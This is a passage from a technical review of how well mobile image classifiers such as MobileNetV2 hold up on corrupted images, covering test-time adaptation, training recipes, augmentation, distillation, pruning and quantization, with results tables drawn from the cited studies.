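| No adaptation | 1 | 9.0 MB | 0.18 s | 44.7 MB | 0.11 s |
| Tent | 1 | 36.0 MB | 0.45 s | 48.0 MB | 0.32 s |
| Tent | 16 | 138.4 MB | 4.4 s | 60.7 MB | 0.40 s |
| Tent | 64 | 466.1 MB | could not run | 101.1 MB | 0.83 s |
| Single-image correction | 1 | 9.0 MB | 0.53 s | 44.7 MB | 0.21 s |

MobileNetV2 needs a fifth of ResNet-18's memory without adaptation, but 4.6 times as much as ResNet-18 when both use Tent with a batch size of 64. This is because each extra image in the batch adds about 6.8 MB for MobileNetV2 and 0.8 MB for ResNet-18.

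The table probably overstates the relative increase, because the figures without adaptation equal four bytes per weight and seem to exclude temporary working memory. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, Danilowski and colleagues found that SHOT, the most accurate method they tested, raised peak memory by only 8%. But they used larger networks than MobileNetV2, and their baseline may include memory used by the surrounding software.

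Another obstacle is that engineers usually merge each batch normalization layer into the convolution before it, which speeds up the network but leaves no separate statistics to correct. Engineers can compromise by merging only the later layers, because correcting the early layers matters most. When Benz and colleagues corrected only the first third of a ResNet-50, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 74.0% to 83.7%, slightly more than when they corrected every layer. Correcting only the last third raised it only to 74.5%. Dong and colleagues merged the deeper half of ResNet-18 and adapted the rest, which cut the time per image from 0.18 to 0.12 seconds but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 37.4% to 36.1%.

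*EmbodiTTA* (2025) saves computation by adapting only when it detects a change in the images. It reaches 33.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C with single images and 414 MB of memory. MECTA, an earlier memory-saving method, needs batches of 16 images and 1,231 MB for similar accuracy. The Jetson board used in the study didn't have enough memory for batches of 64, so those measurements come from a server.

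These benchmarks do not include phones. Danilowski and colleagues give the example of a phone that adapts to its owner's blurred bird pictures, but they ran their measurements on a Raspberry Pi and a Jetson board.

### Single images and changing conditions

A single image gives poor statistics, because its mean and variance reflect what it shows as well as how it is corrupted. Schneider and colleagues therefore mix stored and new values:

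mixed mean = [N/(N + n)] × stored mean + [n/(N + n)] × new mean,

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how many images the stored statistics count for. With one new image and N = 1, the two have equal weight, and ResNet-50's mCE rises to 117.8, worse than AlexNet's. With N = 16, the new image has a weight of about 6%, and mCE falls to 71.4, compared with 76.7 without adaptation. This is worth about four points of accuracy. Eight images with a suitable N achieve most of the possible gain, at 65.0.

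Dong and colleagues' method also gives the new image a weight of 10%, then moves the result back toward the stored values if the image looks very different from the training data. It discards the changes after each image. They compared it with other methods on ResNet-18, using ImageNet-C images whose corruption and severity either changed gradually or switched at random.

| Method | Batch size | Accuracy, gradual change | Accuracy, random order |
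|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 34.5% | 34.1% |
| Tent | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Tent | 64 | 45.4% | 32.3% |
| EATA, which skips unhelpful images | 64 | 46.7% | 37.0% |
| TEMA, which averages over past images | 1 | 43.1% | 28.9% |
| Single-image correction | 1 | 37.1% | 37.1% |

Tent does no better than guessing when it adapts to single images. With 64 images at a time, it raises accuracy by 11 points when conditions change gradually but lowers it when they change in random order. The single-image correction adds about three points in both cases. For a fixed camera in lasting fog, a running average of the normalization statistics is more promising, since Schneider and colleagues found that it came close to full adaptation even with one image at a time. TEMA's results show the risk of using a running average when conditions change suddenly.

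The one-channel example shows why mixed corruptions are difficult. If half of a batch is clean and half is foggy, the combined mean is 12 and the standard deviation is about 2.5. The foggy values of 13 and 15 are still positive after normalization, but the clean values of 8 and 12 become −1.6 and 0, so ReLU outputs zero for the clean images. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, new statistics lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Group normalization had a lower error, 57.3%, because it computes statistics for each image separately.

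Danilowski and colleagues tested a schedule that suits small devices, in which the network adapts occasionally to a small stored set of images and then stays fixed. SHOT, which trains the network on its own predicted labels for these images, raised ResNet-26's accuracy under severe Gaussian noise from 26.9% to 37.1% with 128 images and to about 74% with 8,192. Tent did not improve accuracy with 512 images or fewer. When the stored images had several different corruptions, no method significantly improved accuracy, and SHOT often lowered it.

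Real photographs can also have several corruptions at once, such as frost, fog and snow. Even when SHOT adapted to the exact combination being tested, its accuracy fell from 79.9% with one severe corruption to 39.1% with three.

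## Training methods, augmentation and distillation

Changing the optimizer, the rule that updates a network's weights during training, closed more than half of a mobile network's gap to ResNet-50 on corrupted images. Tang and colleagues trained their widest MobileNetV3 once with SGD and once with AdamW, on the same images and with the same augmentation and number of epochs. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on corrupted images that the general line, fitted earlier to Taori and colleagues' data, predicts from each network's accuracy on clean images.

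| Network and optimizer | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | Predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (width 1.4), SGD | 69.2% | 30.2 | 32.1% |
| MobileNetV3 (width 1.4), AdamW | 73.6% | 36.5 | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50, SGD | 76.3% | 41.4 | 43.5% |

Training MobileNetV3 with AdamW narrows its gap to ResNet-50 from 7.1 points to 2.7 on clean images, a 62% reduction, and from 11.2 to 4.9 on ImageNet-C, a 56% reduction. ResNet-50 stays on SGD in the table, which is a fair comparison because AdamW usually made the ResNet and RegNetX models less robust.

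Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the weight's own gradients, so two weights move by similar amounts even if one's gradient is a thousand times smaller. This difference could matter more in a mobile network, where filters with nine weights alternate with 1×1 filters that have hundreds, but Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

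Their ImageNet-C scores look like plain accuracy on corrupted images, although they define the score as one minus the mean corruption error (mCE), with AlexNet as the reference. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of about 77, so it would score 23 by that definition, not the 41.4 they report. Xiao and colleagues measured a similar accuracy on corrupted images, 40.4%, for the same design.

As accuracies, the three scores are 1.9, 2.3 and 2.1 points below the line. A shortfall of about two points is normal here because the line comes from a slightly easier set of corruptions. AdamW improved MobileNetV3's clean accuracy, and its corrupted accuracy rose by about as much as that improvement predicts, with no sign of extra tolerance of noise or blur.

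Tang and colleagues recommend AdamW for MobileNetV2 as well, although the mobile networks in their optimizer test were MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2. They also used a single learning-rate schedule for each optimizer, so better-tuned SGD might have reduced the difference.

### Two training recipes for ResNet-50

Training can change the larger network's results just as much. Wang and colleagues tested a copy of ResNet-50 with an mCE of 68.0, compared with 76.7 for the copy Hendrycks and Dietterich tested. The first copy is 4.0 points more accurate on clean images and 7.4 points more accurate on corrupted ones.

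The 7.4-point difference between two copies of the same architecture is about as large as the 7.2-point gap that Xiao and colleagues found between MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50. A study that compared an ordinary MobileNetV2 with the better-trained ResNet-50 could therefore report a gap twice as large and mistakenly attribute all of it to architecture. The general line predicts that the rise in clean accuracy would add about eight points, so the newer copy, too, is better on corrupted images mainly because it is a better classifier.

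The earlier copy has the same clean accuracy as PyTorch's older weights. The later copy's clean accuracy doesn't match either of PyTorch's two sets of weights, so accuracy alone doesn't identify its training recipe. PyTorch's newer weights improve ResNet-50 far more than MobileNetV2, so comparisons that use them probably overstate how much of the gap comes from architecture.

In Tang and colleagues' tests, label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class, had little effect on robustness to corruption. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had no clear effect on convolutional networks, and averaging the weights over the course of training made them slightly less robust. Pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, raised its ImageNet-C score only from 41.4 to 42.7. According to the paper's abstract,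 extra data cannot improve the robustness of some lightweight architectures, but the large-scale pretraining experiment covered only ResNet-50 and a transformer.

### How AugMix works

Augmentation alters the training images at random so that a network sees more variety. The standard kind only crops and flips them. AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues designed with corruption in mind, goes further:

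1. It makes three copies of an image and applies to each a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shearing, shifting, or reducing the number of brightness levels.
2. It averages the three results, using random weights that add up to one.
3. It blends this average with the original image in a random proportion, so that the object usually stays recognizable.
4. It repeats the process to get a second altered version, and adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's predictions for the original and the two versions disagree.

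The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three sets of predicted probabilities and m is their average, it is

[KL(p₁, m) + KL(p₂, m) + KL(p₃, m)] / 3,

where KL(p, m) is the sum over classes of p × ln(p/m). Suppose a network that chooses between dog and cat gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 on the original and 0.5 and 0.2 on the altered versions. The average is 0.5, the three KL terms are 0.19, 0 and 0.19, and the penalty is 0.13. It would be zero if all three predictions agreed. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness, so a gain on ImageNet-C reflects tolerance of damage the network has not trained on.

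AugMix raised the ImageNet-C score of Tang and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 41.4 to 44.3. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 71.7 for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, compared with the usual 76.7. This is a gain of about four points of accuracy on corrupted images. Clean accuracy is 76.1%, the same as with ordinary training, so AugMix, unlike the change of optimizer, raises effective robustness.

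The evidence for mobile networks is more limited. Tang and colleagues also trained MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 with AugMix, but they plot the results without giving the numbers and say only that augmentation improved robustness to natural noise in most cases.

### Noise and contrast augmentation on MobileNets

Fadhilah, Warsito and Faridah (2026) tested a simpler method on three mobile networks in *Enhanced Robustness in Image Classification through DistortionMix*. They altered about 30% of the training images, giving each a random change in contrast, mild Gaussian noise, or black and white specks on 1% of the pixels. They started with networks already trained on ImageNet, retrained them on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5.

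| Network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, augmented | Corrupted accuracy, standard | Corrupted accuracy, augmented | Gain on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 88.4% | 91.0% | 61.6% | 68.7% | 7.0 points |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 85.8% | 89.9% | 58.3% | 67.2% | 8.8 points |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 88.0% | 89.7% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 1.8 points |
| VGG-16 | 88.0% | 89.2% | 61.9% | 68.5% | 6.6 points |
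| ResNet-18 | 89.4% | 92.5% | 62.1% | 74.3% | 12.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 94.6% | 68.2% | 77.8% | 9.6 points |
| DenseNet-161 | 92.8% | 95.0% | 67.6% | 80.8% | 13.3 points |

All three mobile networks improve with augmentation, but their gap to the ResNets widens. The gap between MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 grows from 0.4 points with standard training to 5.7 points with augmentation.

Fadhilah and colleagues attribute the mobile networks' weaker results to their limited capacity, but this explanation fits the results poorly. MobileNetV3-Small gains almost five times as much as MobileNetV3-Large, and VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, gains less than MobileNetV2. Network design predicts the gains better than size does. The three MobileNets and four EfficientNets in the study, all built from inverted residual blocks, gain 4.9 points on average, while the five ResNets and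 DenseNets gain 12.0. Every network was trained with SGD, which Tang and colleagues' results suggest is a poor choice for mobile networks, so the optimizer might account for part of the difference.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. Fadhilah and colleagues trained on three of the test corruptions (contrast changes, Gaussian noise and impulse noise), which the benchmark's creators discourage. The paper also gives two different starting learning rates and two different numbers of epochs. Noise on a fifth of the images would not normally add two or three points of clean accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from other differences between the paired runs.

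### Whether strong augmentation overwhelms small networks

Engineers often train mobile networks with weak augmentation because they believe a small network can't fit heavily altered images and loses accuracy when trained on them. Yu, Zhang and Ma (2023), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Model Compression*, tested this with RandAugment, which applies two random operations to each image at a strength from 0 to 30. They shrank networks by setting a fraction of the weights to zero, then looked for the strength that gave each size the highest accuracy on clean images.

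For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, the best augmentation strength was 14 with all its weights, 12 with 20% of them removed, 8 with 40% removed and 4 with 60% removed. At strength 14, augmentation added about 1.5 points to the full network's accuracy, while the highest strengths lowered it by about half a point. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 followed the same trend on CIFAR images, as did MobileNetV2 on ImageNet. The theory that smaller networks can use only weaker augmentation therefore holds for clean accuracy.

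A second experiment complicates the explanation. Yu and colleagues compared three ways of producing a small network:

- Train the full network with strong augmentation, remove weights, and retrain with weak augmentation.
- Remove the weights first, train the small network with strong augmentation, and then retrain it with weak augmentation.
- Train the full network with weak augmentation, remove weights, and retrain with weak augmentation.

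Starting with a full network and strong augmentation gave the highest accuracy for every dataset, architecture and final size tested. The small network could evidently retain something useful from the strongly altered images that it couldn't learn from them directly. It similarly kept the benefit of temporary extra layers after Yu and colleagues removed them. Lack of capacity thus seems to hinder learning more than it limits what the finished network can represent.

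All of these results are for clean images. The augmentation strength that gives the best accuracy on clean images may be too weak for corrupted ones, because stronger augmentation could lower a network's accuracy by half a point on clean photographs and raise it by several points on noisy ones. Tuning augmentation on clean images alone would then leave a mobile network less robust to corruption than it could be.

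### The distillation loss

Knowledge distillation is another way to pass on what a large network has learned. A small network, the student, learns from the probabilities that the large network, the teacher, assigns to every class. An ordinary label identifies an image only as a dog, while the teacher's probabilities also indicate that it looks more like a wolf than a car.

A network produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Distillation often divides the scores by a temperature τ first. Suppose a teacher's scores are 6 for dog, 4 for wolf and 0 for car. With τ = 1, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. With τ = 4, they are 55%, 33% and 12%, so the less likely classes have more influence on the student. Yu and colleagues give the usual loss as

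α × (label loss) + (1 − α) × τ² × (teacher loss).

The label loss is −ln of the probability the student assigns to the correct class. The teacher loss is the sum over classes of −(teacher's probability) × ln(student's probability), with both probabilities computed at temperature τ. It is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor τ² offsets the smaller gradients at high temperatures, and α sets the relative weight of the two losses.

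Distillation could help with corruption because the student trains on the teacher's predictions for the altered image. If a crop cuts off most of a dog, the label still assigns full probability to "dog", while a good teacher spreads its probabilities over several classes. The student then learns how confident to be when an image gives only partial evidence of its class, as foggy and noisy images usually do.

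Distillation from an ordinary teacher may not be enough to improve robustness. Tang and colleagues distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, and do not list distillation among the techniques that clearly affected robustness. Wang and colleagues are more positive, based on results for BiT-50, a variant of ResNet-50. A copy that learned from a larger teacher has an mCE of 52.8, compared with 70.6 for a copy pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned. But the distilled copy is also nine points more accurate on clean images, and from that alone the general line predicts a lead of about 18 points on corrupted images. The actual lead is about 14 points, so this comparison doesn't show that distillation improves robustness beyond its effect on clean accuracy.

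### Apple's reinforced dataset

The best evidence for a mobile student comes from Apple's *Reinforce Data, Multiply Impact* (2023). Faghri, Pouransari and colleagues generated 400 altered versions of each training image with random crops, flips, RandAugment and random erasing, which blanks out part of the picture. They ran the teacher once and stored its ten highest probabilities for each version with the training images, along with the settings that recreate that version. They called the result ImageNet+.

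The stored data occupy 61 GB and took 2,205 GPU hours to produce. Later training runs can use them without running the teacher again, and training MobileNetV3 on them takes only 12% longer than training it on ordinary ImageNet. The student learns only from the teacher's probabilities, without labels and at a temperature of 1.

Faghri and colleagues trained each network for 1,000 epochs on both versions of ImageNet. They report 100 minus mCE, but the table shows mCE itself. Corrupted accuracy is an estimate based on AlexNet's mean error of 78.9%.

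| Network | Training data | Clean accuracy | mCE | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | ImageNet | 75.1% | 78.2 | about 38% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | ImageNet+ | 77.9% | 68.0 | about 46% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 79.6% | 66.8 | about 47% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet+ | 81.7% | 61.0 | about 52% |

With ordinary training, MobileNetV3 trails ResNet-50 by 9.0 points on corrupted images. Reinforced training brings MobileNetV3 within about a point of the ordinarily trained ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also improves with reinforced training, so the gap is still 5.5 points when both networks receive it. Training therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the original gap in this comparison.

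MobileNetV3 gains about eight points of accuracy on corrupted images, when only about five would be expected from its higher clean accuracy. ResNet-50 gains 4.6 points, almost exactly as expected. Effective robustness therefore rises by about three points for MobileNetV3 and hardly changes for ResNet-50, the reverse of the DistortionMix results.

The improvement is hard to attribute to one part of the method. The ordinary MobileNetV3 was trained without RandAugment or random erasing, so the comparison combines the effects of stronger augmentation and distillation. RandAugment normally includes changes in brightness and contrast, which are also ImageNet-C corruptions. Distillation also introduces outside data, because the teacher is an ensemble of four large ResNeXt networks pretrained on Instagram photographs.

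Faghri and colleagues compared teachers for three students, including MobileNetV3, and found that the most accurate single network was usually not the best teacher. Within a family of teachers, students improved as the teacher became more accurate, then leveled off or got worse. Ensembles were consistently better teachers than their individual members. MobileNetV3 reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images when taught by an ensemble of CLIP models, which are trained on images paired with text, and 77.9% when taught by the ResNeXt ensemble.

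MobileNetV3 also gained more from long training on the reinforced data. On ordinary ImageNet, training for 1,000 epochs instead of 150 raised its clean accuracy by 0.4 points and ResNet-50's by 2.2. On ImageNet+, the gains were 1.7 and 2.1 points. Longer training therefore widened the gap between the two networks by 1.8 points with ordinary labels, but by only 0.4 with a strong teacher and varied images.

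As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the lightweight networks gained no accuracy on clean images from the hardest augmentation, even with distillation from the teacher. Faghri and colleagues chose RandAugment and erasing as a compromise across all their architectures, including transformers. MobileNetV3 made its large gain on ImageNet-C with this augmentation, which suggests that a mobile network can benefit from more augmentation than its usual recipe includes.

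### Robustness that fades during training

Yang and colleagues propose that ordinary training also destroys some robustness. They followed a ResNet-18 through training and compared its internal features for clean and corrupted copies of the same images. In the shallow layers, nearest the input, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and then became less similar. The deeper layers showed no such decline. In ResNet-50, AugMix and a modern training recipe reduced the difference between clean and corrupted features in the deep layers but left it almost unchanged in the shallow ones.

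One remedy, early freezing, stops updating the shallow layers after the first part of training. Another, resetting, returns those layers to their weights from an earlier epoch, then continues training with a much lower learning rate. On ImageNet-C, early freezing raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%. Combined with AugMix, resetting lowered mCE from 71.7 to 68.9 but also reduced clean accuracy by two points, while early freezing lowered mCE to 70.8 without reducing clean accuracy.

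One of their own tests casts doubt on the explanation. They froze ResNet-18's shallow layers at different times, from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and later freezing gave slightly lower robustness. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights, so freezing them can't have preserved robust features learned in training. Freezing may instead help by preventing the shallow layers from adapting too closely to fine detail in clean images.

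Yang and colleagues included MobileNetV2 in a comparison on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The mCE values in the table are averages over four corruption benchmarks and aren't comparable with those for the full ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy, standard | mCE, standard | mCE, early freezing | mCE, resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 84.6% | 94.2 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| MobileViT-S | 85.4% | 89.8 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
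| Wide ResNet-50 | 85.6% | 88.0 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 91.6% | 71.4 | 66.7 | 70.1 |

Early freezing improves MobileNetV2 by less than two points and Wide ResNet-50 by about eleven. MobileViT-S, a small network that combines convolution with self-attention, also gains little. EfficientFormer-L1, a transformer designed for mobile speeds, gains more, so some efficient designs do benefit from the method.

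With standard training, MobileNetV2 and Wide ResNet-50 differ by one point in clean accuracy and 6.2 points in mCE. Early freezing widens the mCE gap to 15.4, and resetting widens it to 16.2. If late training damages the shallow layers, it harms Wide ResNet-50 more than MobileNetV2, so it can't explain MobileNetV2's higher mCE.

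## Pruning and quantization

Engineers often shrink a trained network further before installing it on a device. Pruning removes some of its weights, and quantization stores its numbers with fewer bits. Comparing a network with its compressed version is a more direct test of whether efficiency reduces robustness than comparing MobileNetV2 with ResNet-50, because the architecture stays the same. The best-known results conflict. In one study, pruning reduced accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones. In another, some networks classified corrupted images better after pruning removed 95% of their weights.

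### How pruning works

Magnitude pruning replaces the weights closest to zero with zero. Suppose a filter has the weights 0.8, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.02, and its inputs are 2, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1. Its output is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.02 = 1.42. Pruning the last three weights changes the output to 1.40 and gives a sparsity, or share of weights removed, of 50%.

Pruning the filter's small weights lowers its noise gain, the sum of its squared weights, only from 0.993 to 0.980, so it passes on nearly as much noise as before. The small weights could still matter on corrupted images if they respond to features that remain visible when noise or blur hides the main ones.

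Retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the missing ones. Gradual magnitude pruning combines the two steps by removing weights during training, quickly at first and then more slowly. After a fraction p of the pruning period, the sparsity is

final sparsity × [1 − (1 − p)³].

If the target is to prune 90% of the weights, the network has already lost 79% of them halfway through pruning. The pruned weights become scattered zeros, which save time only on hardware that can skip them. Structured pruning removes whole filters instead, which also speeds up ordinary processors.

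### Pruned networks that became more fragile

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, applied gradual magnitude pruning to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They tested the networks on corrupted images and averaged the results over five severities. The table covers the twelve ImageNet-C corruptions for which they give figures.

| Test images | Unpruned | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Loss at 90% |
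|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 4.1 points |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 12.5 points |
| Shot noise | 43.8% | 39.9% | 30.8% | 13.0 points |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 16.9 points |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 47.5% | 44.7% | 5.1 points |
| Glass blur | 40.9% | 38.8% | 36.9% | 4.0 points |
| Zoom blur | 37.2% | 34.6% | 31.8% | 5.4 points |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 5.8 points |
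| Brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 5.4 points |
| Contrast | 42.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 4.3 points |
| Elastic stretching | 57.1% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 4.3 points |
| Pixelation | 57.3% | 54.9% | 51.3% | 6.0 points |
| JPEG compression | 65.8% | 63.5% | 60.6% | 5.2 points |
| Average of the twelve | 50.6% | 48.1% | 43.3% | 7.3 points |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize a 40% relative loss of accuracy on a single corruption, a figure that later papers often repeat. In the text they attribute it to shot noise, but their detailed results list it under impulse noise, where accuracy falls by 17 points, or 40% of its starting value.

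The average loss on corrupted images is close to what the drop in clean accuracy predicts. The general line fitted to Taori and colleagues' data predicts a loss of about seven points when clean accuracy falls from 76.7% to 72.6%. The two CondenseNets showed a similar pattern. But the loss is uneven across corruption types. At 90% sparsity, ResNet-50 loses an average of 14 points under noise but only five under the other nine corruptions.

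Choosing a smaller network doesn't have this effect. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNet-18 was 6.3 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images and about six points less accurate under noise. Compared with switching to ResNet-18, heavily pruning ResNet-50 reduces clean accuracy less but reduces accuracy under noise more than twice as much. This comparison is rough because the two studies' noisy images differ in difficulty. Pruning ResNet-50 to 70% sparsity reduces its accuracy under noise by only about four points.

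Hooker and colleagues also looked for the ordinary test images that pruning affects most. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity and checked whether pruning changed the most common prediction for each image. At 90% sparsity, it did for 10% of the images. In a study with 85 volunteers, the affected images more often showed several objects (59%, compared with 40% of the others) or needed a fine distinction between similar classes (44%, compared with 9%). They were not more likely to be blurred, pixelated or otherwise damaged. Pruning's weakness under heavy artificial noise therefore doesn't seem to extend to the mild flaws in ordinary photographs.

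### Pruned object detectors

Cygert and Czyżewski (2021), in *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*, found a similar sensitivity to noise in Faster R-CNN, a system that locates and labels objects. They trained it on Cityscapes street scenes, pruned it gradually, and tested it on medium-severity corruptions. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 1. Augmented training here includes color changes, blur and Gaussian noise.

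| Detector | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, unpruned | 0.352 | 0.0 | 0.049 | 0.152 | 0.146 |
| Standard training, 70% of filters removed | 0.330 | 0.0 | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| Augmented training, unpruned | 0.367 | 0.194 | 0.126 | 0.258 | 0.271 |
| Augmented training, 70% of filters removed | 0.324 | 0.103 | 0.113 | 0.221 | 0.232 |

With augmented training, pruning removes almost half of the detector's score under noise but only a tenth under blur. Cygert and Czyżewski conclude that pruning harms detection heavily under noise and only slightly under blur. This doesn't hold for standard training, where pruning removes more than half of the score under blur. The score under noise is already zero before pruning, so it can't fall.

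Lighter pruning can lower the score on corrupted images without lowering it on clean ones. With standard training, removing 30% of the filters left the clean score at 0.352 but lowered the score under blur from 0.049 to 0.037 and under weather corruptions from 0.152 to 0.134.

Cygert and Czyżewski also trained detectors on daytime photographs from another collection and tested them on real photographs taken at night. Removing 70% of the filters lowered the night score from 0.392 to 0.340. Augmented training recovered most of that loss, raising the pruned detector's score to 0.381.

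### Pruned networks that became more robust

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, suspected that earlier studies had used unsuitable pruning methods. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10, across several network designs and sparsities from 50% to 95%. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, without special augmentation.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
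|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 95.1% | 73.7% |
| Pruning once, then fine-tuning | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 93.9% | 73.0% |
| Weight rewinding | 95.1% | 74.3% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.7% | 75.6% |
| Edge-popup | 92.7% | 73.4% |
| Biprop | 92.1% | 73.4% |

Both rewinding methods repeat a cycle:

1. Train the network fully.
2. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights.
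3. Return the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, to its value from early in training. Weight rewinding also returns the surviving weights to their early values.
4. Train again and repeat.

After 13 rounds, about 5.5% of the weights (0.8¹³) remain. Weight rewinding comes from the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone.

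Edge-popup and biprop start with a random network and learn which connections to keep, without adjusting the weights. The remaining weights need only one bit each. At 80% sparsity, one version of edge-popup reached 76.7% accuracy on corrupted images, three points above the unpruned network. It was 1.4 points less accurate than that network on clean images, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the gain.

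### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different tasks and networks. Both tested gradual magnitude pruning at 90% sparsity, which lowered accuracy by 7.3 points for ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images but by only 0.8 points for ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The pruned ResNet-50 has about 2.6 million weights to separate 1,000 classes, while the pruned ResNet-18 has 1.1 million to separate ten.

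The pruning method also affects accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. With a single round of pruning and fine-tuning, ResNet-18's accuracy on these images was 73.6% at 80% sparsity, 71.5% at 90% and 68.0% at 95%. With learning-rate rewinding, it stayed close to 76% at all three sparsities.

Rewinding also takes far more training. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the unpruned network for 160 epochs, while 13 rounds of rewinding take about 2,080. To find which part of the procedure helps, they changed the fine-tuning method step by step. More fine-tuning raised corrupted accuracy from 68.0% to 70.9%, and rewinding the learning rate once raised it to 72.6%. Dividing the pruning into four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%, but even four rounds take about 750 epochs. Without an unpruned network trained for as long, we can't tell how much of the gain over the original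 comes from sparsity and how much from extra training.

Hooker and colleagues' results are more relevant to someone pruning an ImageNet network in the usual way. The CIFAR-10 results show that pruning doesn't have to reduce robustness, at least on an easier task with a large training budget.

The memory that pruning saves can also hold a second network. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained one sparse ResNet-18 with AugMix and another with Gaussian noise, then chose between them by comparing the spatial frequencies of a batch of 100 test images with those of the training images. The pair reached 91.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 89.2% for one unpruned network trained with AugMix. They estimate that the pair takes 4.5 MB and the unpruned network 45 MB, but they leave out the memory needed to record which weights survive. They also note that achieving the savings would require specialized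 hardware.

### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each 32-bit number with a small integer. In the form that Xiao and colleagues give, a number r becomes

q = round(r/S) − Z,

and the network recovers it approximately as S × (q + Z). S is the step between neighboring values, and Z shifts the range when it isn't centered on zero.

Eight bits can represent the integers from −128 to 127. With S = 0.01 and Z = 0, these integers cover numbers from −1.28 to 1.27. A weight of 0.237 becomes 24, which stands for 0.24, an error of 0.003. Four bits can represent only 16 integers, so S must increase to 0.16 to cover about the same range. The same weight then becomes 1, which stands for 0.16, an error of 0.077. Eight-bit weights take a quarter of the original storage, and four-bit weights take an eighth.

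Post-training quantization rounds a finished network. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network trains, so the weights can adapt to it.

### Why depthwise layers are hard to quantize

Simple quantization uses one step size for an entire layer, based on its largest and smallest weights. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) gives the example of a layer in which one channel's weights run from −128 to 128 and another's from −0.5 to 0.5. The step is about 1, so every weight in the second channel rounds to zero and the channel stops working.

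The channels in MobileNetV2's first depthwise layer differ in this way. *Low Power Inference for On-Device Visual Recognition with a Quantization-Friendly Solution* (2019) attributes the problem to depthwise convolution processing each channel independently while the software computes one range for all of them.

Merging batch normalization into the convolution can widen the differences in weight size between channels. It changes each weight w to γw/σ, where γ is the channel's learned scale and σ is its stored standard deviation. With γ = 1, a weight of 0.1 stays at 0.1 if σ is 1 but becomes 10 if σ is 0.01. A channel with almost constant output can therefore end up with very large weights, which determine the step size for the whole layer. *Fighting Quantization Bias With Bias* (2019) identifies channels that always output zero as a major source of MobileNet's accuracy loss.

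*Data-Free Quantization* cites a fall in MobileNetV2's clean accuracy from 70.9% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, after simple 8-bit quantization. *Low Power Inference* reports a fall to 1.23%. ResNet-50 lost at most 0.6 points with the two post-training 8-bit methods that Hooker and colleagues tried. *Do All MobileNets Quantize Poorly?* (2021) reports that rounding errors build up more from layer to layer in networks with depthwise separable convolutions.

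Using a separate step size for each channel avoids most of this damage. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) reports that MobileNetV2 reaches 70.65% accuracy with this method, compared with 71.72% at full precision. Not all hardware supports per-channel step sizes, but quantization-aware training also limits the loss to about one percentage point.

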